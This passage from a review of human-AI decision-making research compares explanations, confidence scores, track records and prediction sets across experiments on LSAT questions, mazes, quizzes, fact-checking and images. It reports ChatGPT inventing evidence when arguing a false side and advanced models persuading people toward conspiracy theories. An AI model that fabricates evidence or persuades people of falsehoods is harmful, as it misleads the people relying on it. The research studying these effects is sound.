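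The content of the explanations may matter more. The expert texts included arguments for wrong answers, written to sound as convincing as the explanations of right ones. Cohen and colleagues instead prompted ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the question. A reader can compare these assessments and may find that the AI's choice is not the best. That would bring the text closer to what Fok and Weld mean by an explanation that supports verification. However, Cohen and colleagues did not vary the content separately from the author, so the AI's better writing or logic could also explain the gap.

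Their conclusion that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance also needs caution. The preliminary experiment supports it, since confidence rose but accuracy did not. But in both main experiments, the extra aid that people rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy. That aid was the probabilities on the puzzles and the AI's explanations on the LSAT.

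### Quiz experts who saw both

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also found explanations to be a more reliable guide than confidence scores. In its two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players worked in teams with a pool of 16 AI systems. For some questions, the people on a team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

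The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI system was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of their two AI answers in hindsight. The teams were strongly complementary, though having two AI systems made complementarity easier to achieve. In more than half of the revised answers that Gor and colleagues analysed, the team adopted an answer that both systems agreed on.

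An experienced quiz player watched recordings of the matches and noted what the teams mentioned when they chose among conflicting answers. In about three-quarters of these 307 decisions, they relied on their own knowledge, and 91% of those choices were right. They relied on an AI's explanation in about 30 decisions and were right in 25. They relied on a confidence score in about 11 and were right in 6.

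There are too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. Even if the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Because every team saw both signals, they may have relied on the score only when the explanations were unhelpful and the question was hard. The study also excludes decisions in which none of the available answers was right, which raises every method's success rate.

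There is nonetheless good reason to expect scores to do badly here, because the 16 systems came from different developers and each reported confidence on its own scale. A system that was 93% confident was not necessarily more likely to be right than one that was 87% confident. In one match, teammates had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The system with 93% confidence reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, while the one with 87% confidence gave a clear explanation for the right answer, nitrogen. Gor and colleagues found that choosing by confidence was close to chance when people and AI disagreed, which is when a score is needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

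People tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. Grounding the explanation in evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked high both for gaining people's trust and for indicating a right answer. Explanations that cited specific clues made people about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

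Teams also had to rely on an AI teammate's past performance alone, without an explanation or a confidence score, when deciding whether to mute it. On questions where any player could answer first, they could mute the AI in advance if they thought it would lose them points. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer beforehand. Most mutings came too late, after the AI had already lost them points. But the result supports the philosophers who think that a track record can guide trust, at least when people see the outcomes and can act on them within minutes.

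### What separates the tasks

Whether explanations help more than confidence scores depends partly on how good the scores are. Explanations did better on the LSAT questions in the later experiment and seemingly in the quiz, and the scores in both were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Explanations added nothing measurable on the reviews, where the score was calibrated and separated right from wrong answers well. This is what we would expect from Guo and colleagues' measure, because an explanation can add less when the score already marks most of the doubtful cases.

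Explanations do not always help when the confidence score is poor, though. In the fact-checking experiment, the score was uninformative, and explanations still made no difference to people's decisions. Everyone could open the documents, so an explanation that pointed to a passage gave them little they could not find themselves. People answering LSAT questions had no such source, so a short assessment of each option may have done part of the reasoning for them.

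Fok and Weld argue that the task must also let a person check the AI's reason. A salary chart does not allow this, but the reader of an LSAT explanation can compare it with the argument on the page, and a quiz expert can compare an explanation with the clues and their own knowledge. On this reading, explanations are most likely to help when people can judge a reason they would not have thought of, and when the confidence score is too crude to show which answers to doubt.

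This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in their models, participants, incentives and kinds of explanation. A cleaner test would keep the questions and the AI's answers fixed, and independently vary whether people see an explanation and whether the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones well. If the explanation that did best on the LSAT still improved accuracy when shown with a good score, it would be adding something the score doesn't provide. If it no longer helped, its advantage on the LSAT would have come from compensating for a poor score.

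### Why no difference does not mean equal

Several of these studies found no significant difference between a score alone and a score with explanations. This does not show that the two are equally good, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. To show equivalence, researchers must first choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the data rule out anything larger.

The beer-review experiment comes close to that standard. Scores varied little from person to person, and each group had about 100 people. Based on the published figures, the plausible effect of adding highlights ranges from about 2.5 percentage points worse to half a point better, so those highlights are very unlikely to have helped much on that task.

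The smaller studies are much less precise. The salary experiment had 28 people per group and 16 cases per person, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly five percentage points either way. With 20 people per group and ten puzzles each, it is about ten points. In the worked example on the value of signals, an explanation added one point of accuracy for a person who already had a good confidence score. Even if participants' accuracy varied as little as it did on the beer reviews, an experiment would need nearly 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that gain. Pooling many experiments can help, but only if they tested similar things.

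An average effect of zero can also depend on how accurate the AI is. Suppose explanations raise a team's accuracy by one point on cases the AI gets right and lower it by five points on cases it gets wrong. With an AI that is 84% accurate, like the one that judged the reviews, these effects almost cancel out, so the experiment would show no average effect even though explanations had changed people's decisions in both kinds of cases. The same explanations would lower the team's accuracy by 1.4 points with an AI that is 60% accurate and raise it by 0.7 points with one that is 95% accurate.

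## Experiments on which explanations help people catch errors and learn

An explanation can expose a mistake only if someone checks it, and checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice made partly to save this effort. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, but people will solve the problem themselves or check the AI's work when the benefit seems worth it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking much easier. For example, reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much work as answering the question.

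Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person earns 50 cents for each right answer. If checking let the person correct every error, it would add an average of 10 cents per question to their earnings. If a right answer earned only one cent, checking would add a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

A confidence score would help people judge how much a check is worth, while a good explanation would make the check easier. For example, if a low score signals a 40% chance of error, checking that answer is worth 20 cents instead of 10. Scores and explanations might therefore work well together, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did not include confidence scores in their experiments.

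### Mazes of rising difficulty

Their five experiments had 731 participants in total. Each maze was a grid with 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side and four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

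In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the reduction as a model coefficient of 1.74, apparently on a log-odds scale. If so, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 5.7, with a plausible range from 2.4 to 16. A person who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 15% of them with the path.

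Another 170 people saw the path as written directions (such as "left, up, right"). The directions described the same route as the drawing, but people who read them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. On both medium and large mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times those of people who saw the drawing. An ideal user would get the same value from either version, but real people did worse with the written one because it took more effort to use.

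Among 114 people solving the largest mazes, raising the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer from the AI by a factor of about 2.5. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with its answer and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

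The most obvious explanation, a path that turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, eliminated overreliance, as none of the fifteen people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect a wall crossing could reject the path without a person's help. A confidence score that fell to zero whenever the path turned blue would also have identified every error.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test for explanations because, as Fok and Weld point out, a path is much easier to check than to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text, and stopped two studies early when the effects looked small. Many participants said they had skimmed the passages for key words, so the highlights saved them little work. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the main evidence comes from a task the researchers chose after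 another had failed. The maze experiments also had no group that worked alone throughout, so they are more direct evidence of reduced overreliance than of complementarity.

### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write a convincing paragraph in support of a wrong answer, whereas a wrong path through a maze has to cross a wall somewhere. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how people respond when a model does this. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged about 78% of them correctly.

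| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 59% without either, but both groups scored below ChatGPT alone. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with the paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice anything wrong.

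People who rejected a wrong verdict most often said the explanation had contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then listed facts showing that it was true. Seeing the Wikipedia paragraphs as well as the explanation helped somewhat, but there were so few people that the improvement could have been chance. Showing both also eliminated the time savings.

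Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, without a verdict, reduced overreliance but made its right answers less useful. Accuracy rose by 21 points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and fell by 14 on those it got right. If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, two-sided arguments would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could invent evidence for the wrong side. For example, the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked fifth for career wins, but ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third when arguing for a false claim about him.

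Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can still argue persuasively for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which several advanced models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The experiments show that fluency is a poor guide to truth. They don't measure how often an AI adviser would mislead people, because the conversations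 were designed to persuade and nobody was checking an AI's answer to a question.

### Sources and contradictions

People can check a written explanation more easily if it comes with evidence from other sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four. The researchers prepared Theta's explanations with ChatGPT and its links to sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine.

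| What Theta provided | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A link gives readers somewhere to check an answer, though it reveals nothing about how the AI reached that answer.

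The benefits were still modest. Averaged across the two columns, people's scores were 44.5% with only the answer, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The ranking also depends on the AI's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would do best with both aids, scoring about 74%, against about 69% with links alone. Accepting every answer would score 90%, and people with both aids would fall short of that mainly because they would still reject a fifth of the right answers.

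Links did not help more partly because 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Since people chose whether to click, some of this gap may come from differences in the people or their questions. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, which is not always so in practice.

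People also caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time with these three explanations and 16.7% with the other nine. The three questions involved may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer that the explanation contradicted.

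Given these results, the success of the AI-written LSAT explanations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment looks like an exception. Theta's readers had no argument on the page to compare with its explanations, and mostly saw one confidently worded account of facts they did not know.

### What people learn for later

The experiments so far measured decisions people made with the AI's help. An explanation might also teach people something they can use without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on a fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each fact, participants answered one question as an initial test, one with help, and one as a final test without help.

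The measure of learning is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieves between the two tests. With accuracy as a fraction, it is

(final − initial) / (1 − initial)

for someone who improves, so going from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. For someone who gets worse, it is the loss as a share of their initial accuracy. For comparison, participants also answered some questions without the AI and found out only whether they were right.

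| Help from the AI | People | Learning with this help | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only explanations given without a recommendation taught people significantly more than simple feedback did. People then had to work out for themselves which meal the fact favoured. When the AI also recommended a meal, they could accept the answer and ignore the reason. Asking people for their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not solve this problem. All three kinds of help improved people's decisions while they had it, and a repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same results.

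No single experiment compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation, so that comparison is between people in different experiments. The screen also drew attention to the explanation in one case and to the recommended meal in the others. The AI was never wrong, so the study did not test whether people would also learn false facts.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people can learn even when they see an AI's recommendation, if the explanation addresses a mistake they are likely to make. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for this choice. In a contrastive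 explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and why pilates was better for flexibility. A model trained on other people's answers predicted the likely mistake.

Participants then chose exercises for five new characters without help. Their scores, adjusted for how well they had done at the start, were 47% for those who had seen contrastive explanations, 39% for those who had seen ordinary ones, and 32% for those who had never had the AI. People whose explanations contrasted the AI's choice with a random exercise instead of the predicted one scored 41%, though the difference from 47% could be chance. The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable than the others because the researchers removed very low scorers only from the groups that used the AI.

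Contrastive explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. People accepted 58% of its wrong recommendations with both contrastive and ordinary explanations. Their accuracy while using the AI was 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones, well below the AI's own 71.4%. The design may be partly responsible, because whenever the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its choice with an even worse exercise, so people never saw the case for the right one.

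### Whether a confidence score could teach the same thing

None of these learning experiments gave people confidence scores, but the meal questions provide indirect evidence. With only two meals to choose from, people who were told whether their answer was right also knew which meal was correct. They still learned less from this than from an explanation. A recommendation with a confidence score would give them the same information with less certainty. Over hundreds of cases they might pick up some patterns, and low scores might show them what to study, but a score contains no facts about nutrition or exercise.

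Explanations can therefore improve a person's skill, which confidence scores probably cannot do. This doesn't mean that people need to understand the AI. A fact about avocados explains why an answer is correct without revealing how a model reached it, and a textbook could supply the same fact. In Chen and colleagues' terms, participants learned about the task decision boundary, not the model's. The case for looking inside a model is stronger when the model has learned something that no textbook contains, which is why researchers have tried teaching chess grandmasters concepts taken from a program that plays better than they do.

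Greater skill also does not guarantee complementarity, because the team has to outscore both the person alone and the AI alone, and greater skill raises the person's score. After the exercise experiment, even the most improved group scored only 47% alone, so the AI would still have been the better choice for most cases.

A person's skill helps the team most on cases where the AI is weak. In the thousand-case example, a person who takes over the AI's 400 low-confidence cases gets 320 of them right, and the team scores 89%. If earlier explanations had raised the person's accuracy on those cases from 80% to 85%, they would get 340 right and the team would score 91%. The confidence score would identify the cases to hand over, and the person would not need explanations while deciding them. This assumes that the skill lasts, but both studies tested people within the same session.

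### The same explanation, different readers

In the third meal experiment and its repeat, people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) learned more from explanations without recommendations than other people (0.39 compared with 0.26). The two groups did not differ significantly when they got only feedback, or feedback and an explanation after answering.

Buçinca and colleagues found no such difference with contrastive explanations. They did find one for a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs. After seeing contrastive explanations, people high in this trait scored 52% on the final test, compared with 42% for those low in it.

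In the maze experiments, by contrast, need for cognition made no clear difference on the largest mazes. On medium mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that people who enjoy mental effort less benefited more from a drawn path. This could be because the path leaves the reader little to work out, whereas a bare fact about nutrition leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Who benefits may therefore depend on how much effort the explanation demands.

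Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, studied team performance in a location-guessing game. The form of explanation that helped produce complementarity depended on participants' traits, such as openness and experience. They suggest tailoring explanations to the user.

A designer would first have to know which traits to measure, and these studies differ on that. Asking people which explanation helped them most is unlikely to resolve the question, because in the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less.

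## Experiments on confidence displays and other aids that explain nothing

An experiment without explanations can still test whether people need them, if it records the accuracy of the people, the AI and the team. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports all three. In this experiment, 272 people judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. Participants practised on ten other cases first and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

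| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| AI alone | 80.0% |

In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than people without the AI. Both groups also scored above the AI, although Behzad and colleagues did not test whether that difference was significant. With about 55 people per group, the margin of error on each score is roughly 2.4 points, so the confidence group's lead over the AI is just large enough to be unlikely to come from chance, but the accuracy group's lead could be chance. In the salary experiment of Papantonis and Belle, people who saw a confidence score and no explanation also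 did better than both the AI and their own first answers.

### A track record on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues worked out the AI's accuracy on similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about each person's group, such as 82.5% of the time. The tree could also have supplied reasons, but the researchers thought these would overwhelm participants, so they showed only the number.

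*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad et al., 2026) uses this experiment to argue that doctors should see how an AI has performed on similar past cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The results support the weaker claim that this record may have misled people less than a confidence score did. Half of the AI's errors came with a reassuringly high figure and half with a low one. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw its record had 45% lower odds of accepting an error with a low figure, but 88% higher odds of accepting one with a high figure. For people who saw the confidence score, the odds were 39% lower and 179% higher. But the difference between the record and the score could be chance, and the confidence group was slightly more accurate overall.

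Both groups' decisions improved, but neither group reported understanding the AI better than people who saw only its answers.

### When the AI is weaker than the person

The effect of a confidence display can depend on which AI produces it. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants classified each photograph alone, then again after seeing advice from an image-recognition network. The study used three networks, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. About half of the participants saw only the network's top answer. The others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

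With the most accurate network, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, that is a gain of about two percentage points. With the least accurate network, the shading lowered the odds by 23%, a drop of about five points for the same person. The shading made no clear difference with the middle network.

Even so, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones with every network, with or without the confidence shading. The least accurate network did worse than people's first answers, so the teams that used it must have beaten both the network and the people alone. These teams achieved complementarity even when people saw only the network's answers, and they did better that way than with the shading.

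Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains the harm. Of the three networks, the least accurate had not been trained on distorted images, and its confidence matched its accuracy least closely. People who saw its confidence had 56% higher odds of changing their answer. But the networks differed in accuracy as well as calibration, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The shading also revealed the network's second and third choices, which a single confidence score would not.

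### Confidence that is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with the AI's answer and confidence. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, each person judged 30 more without learning which answers were right.

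| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

People scored 65.1% on these photographs without the AI. Assuming every group started at that accuracy, the team with calibrated confidence reached about 77%, well above both the people and the AI alone. The other two teams reached about 72%, only slightly above the AI. A ten-point error in average confidence therefore lowered the team's accuracy by about five points and removed most of its lead over the AI. No group saw the AI's answer without a confidence score, so it is unclear how much the score itself contributed.

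Excessive confidence led people to accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, while low confidence led them to accept fewer right answers but no fewer wrong ones. This is odd, because if the three confidence scores had differed only in their average, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen or fallen together. The scores may also have differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

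Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the miscalibration. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the problem, but their gains in accuracy, 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, were not significantly better than before. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, instead of adjusting the confidence numbers up or down, and rejected more of its right answers than people with the calibrated AI did.

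### When exaggeration helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, reached the opposite result by deliberately exaggerating confidence. Their participants answered questions with two possible answers about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers rather than a computer model's output, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was exaggerated.

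The researchers first recorded how people responded to this advice. People changed their response about half of the time. From these records, the researchers trained one model to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the way of exaggerating the confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. If A is the original confidence on a log-odds scale, measured in favour of the recommended answer, the confidence that people see is

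1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula leaves the scores unchanged. Raising β to 1 would turn 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%. The formula never changes the recommended answer or the order of the scores, so it cannot make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones and can only make people follow the advice more.

New participants, 50 for each task, then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among a further group of British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on city photographs. The gains were larger where the advice was more accurate.

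The accuracy of the advice probably also explains why exaggeration helped here but hurt in Li and colleagues' experiment. The advice on the paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone scored about 64%. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an AI with 70% accuracy advised people with 65% accuracy on a choice between three cities, so both could be wrong and still disagree. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong cities, the AI would be right in only about half of disagreements, so people needed to know which of its answers to accept.

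The gains probably fell short of complementarity, at least on the paintings. In the first round, people given advice that was about 80% accurate scored between 74% and 77%, depending on the task. Even if exaggeration added 8.5 points to the 75.5% they scored on paintings, they would reach only 84%, below the 90% accuracy of the advice in the later round. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method is not ready for practical use and can mislead people. Their participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration.

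### People's own confidence

People have to compare an AI's confidence score with their own chance of being right to use it well, but the score can distort that comparison. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to each make 120 income predictions and state their confidence in every one. Participants made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone. The AI was 80% accurate and about 80% confident on average. People's own predictions were about 64% accurate throughout.

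During the middle stage, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, even though they stated it before seeing the AI's answer to each question. It stayed closer after the AI was gone. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, and among people who received feedback, the change after the AI was gone was not statistically significant. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision or made the decision itself.

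This drift is a problem for any rule of following whoever is more confident. A person who knows they are right 64% of the time would usually give way to an AI that is 80% confident. If that person's confidence drifted up to 80%, they would often override the AI despite being no better at the task. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so practice may account for part of the change. The results on feedback suggest that people need to see how often they are right, not only how often the AI is.

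*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews evidence about people's confidence in themselves when they use AI. In one experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people answered LSAT questions with a language model's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about four. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimate their competence tend to reject advice they should accept. Ma and colleagues found that people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves rely on an AI more sensibly. Calibrating the AI's confidence is therefore not enough, because people's confidence in themselves also needs to be calibrated.

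### Scores adjusted to the person

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used a card game to test whether people make better use of an AI's score when it is human-aligned, meaning it fits their own confidence. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess.

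The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards were skewed towards the AI's number. If the pile had more red cards than that number implied, the visible cards tended to include too few red ones. In two better-aligned groups, the visible cards were either a fair sample or skewed away from the AI's number. When people first guessed the less likely colour, they switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one.

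Much of that difference may come from the cards themselves. People in the poorly aligned group saw cards that repeated information the AI gave, so the AI's number added less information. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were skewed in the same way and only the AI's number changed. That number was recalibrated separately for each level of human confidence, using data from 302 other people. The recalibration cut the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and made people about two points more likely to end on the better colour. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been the better colour and weak when it had not.

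The four groups differed very little in the best score that a consistent player could have achieved. In theory, a misaligned confidence score can limit even such a player, but that limit was not what held people back here. Alignment seems to have helped mostly by making the AI's confidence score easier to use. The main analysis compares the groups with one another, not with the AI, so it doesn't show whether they achieved complementarity.

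### Confidence in words

Language models often express confidence through wording instead of a number. A later study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), compared the confidence implied by a model's internal probabilities with people's confidence in its answers after reading them. People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the model's probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's reliability that its usual wording did not convey.

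Longer explanations made the problem worse. According to Koch, they made the experiments' 301 participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. When the researchers had the model reword its explanations to match its internal confidence, people's judgments became better calibrated, and people got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from a similar change, but language models did most of the rating in their study.

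Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues judged how likely the model was to be right but did not combine its answers with their own, so the study cannot show complementarity. It does suggest that a fair comparison of explanations with confidence scores should control for length, because a longer text can raise trust regardless of its content.

### Prediction sets

An AI can offer a shortlist of answers instead of stating how confident it is in one. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such a shortlist, called a prediction set. It works with any model that gives a probability to each possible answer, and needs only some past cases whose right answers are known.

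Suppose developers want the set to contain the right answer 80% of the time and have nine labelled photographs. For each photograph, they look up the probability the model gave to the correct label: 95%, 90%, 88%, 80%, 70%, 65%, 50%, 30% and 10%. They use the eighth highest, 30%, as the cut-off. For a new photograph, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 48% to dog, 35% to cat and 17% to bear, the set is dog and cat. If it gives 92% to dog, the set is dog alone.

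The method works because a tenth photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its correct label therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of reaching the cut-off. With *n* past cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the cut-off is the probability in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the sets may contain the correct label less often for a difficult group of photographs. The guarantee fails if new photographs differ systematically from the old ones.

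Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and their colleagues have studied systems in which people must choose from the AI's set of answers, so they do not have to decide when to trust the AI. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to deferral, because the AI decides when the set has one answer and the person decides when it has both. With more options, the AI can rule out some answers and let the person choose among the rest. Suppose the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and people pick it 92% of the time when it is there. The team would be right in about 87% of cases, which would be complementarity if the person scored 80% alone and the AI 85%.

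*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 people. Those who had to choose from the prediction set were more accurate than those who could also give an answer outside it. Part of the reason is that an answer outside the set can be right only when the set omits the right answer. If the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, that happens in one case in 20, and people would need to be very good at recognising those cases for the extra freedom to make them more accurate.

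*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of complementarity. In this experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. The system used an AI agent to narrow the actions available at each step, and the player chose among those that remained. Players with this help outperformed unaided players by about 30% and the AI agent by more than 2%, even though the agent was much better at the game than unaided players. The system gave players no reasons for the restrictions. However, the researchers used data on how people played to tune how much choice the system left them, so players did not have to learn when to rely on it.

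The restriction can cause errors, because someone who knows the right answer cannot give it when the set leaves it out. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) found a trade-off between raising average accuracy and avoiding cases in which people fail only because of the system. A doctor who remains responsible for the patient might reasonably refuse to work under this restriction, even if it reduced errors overall.

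### Learning where the AI fails

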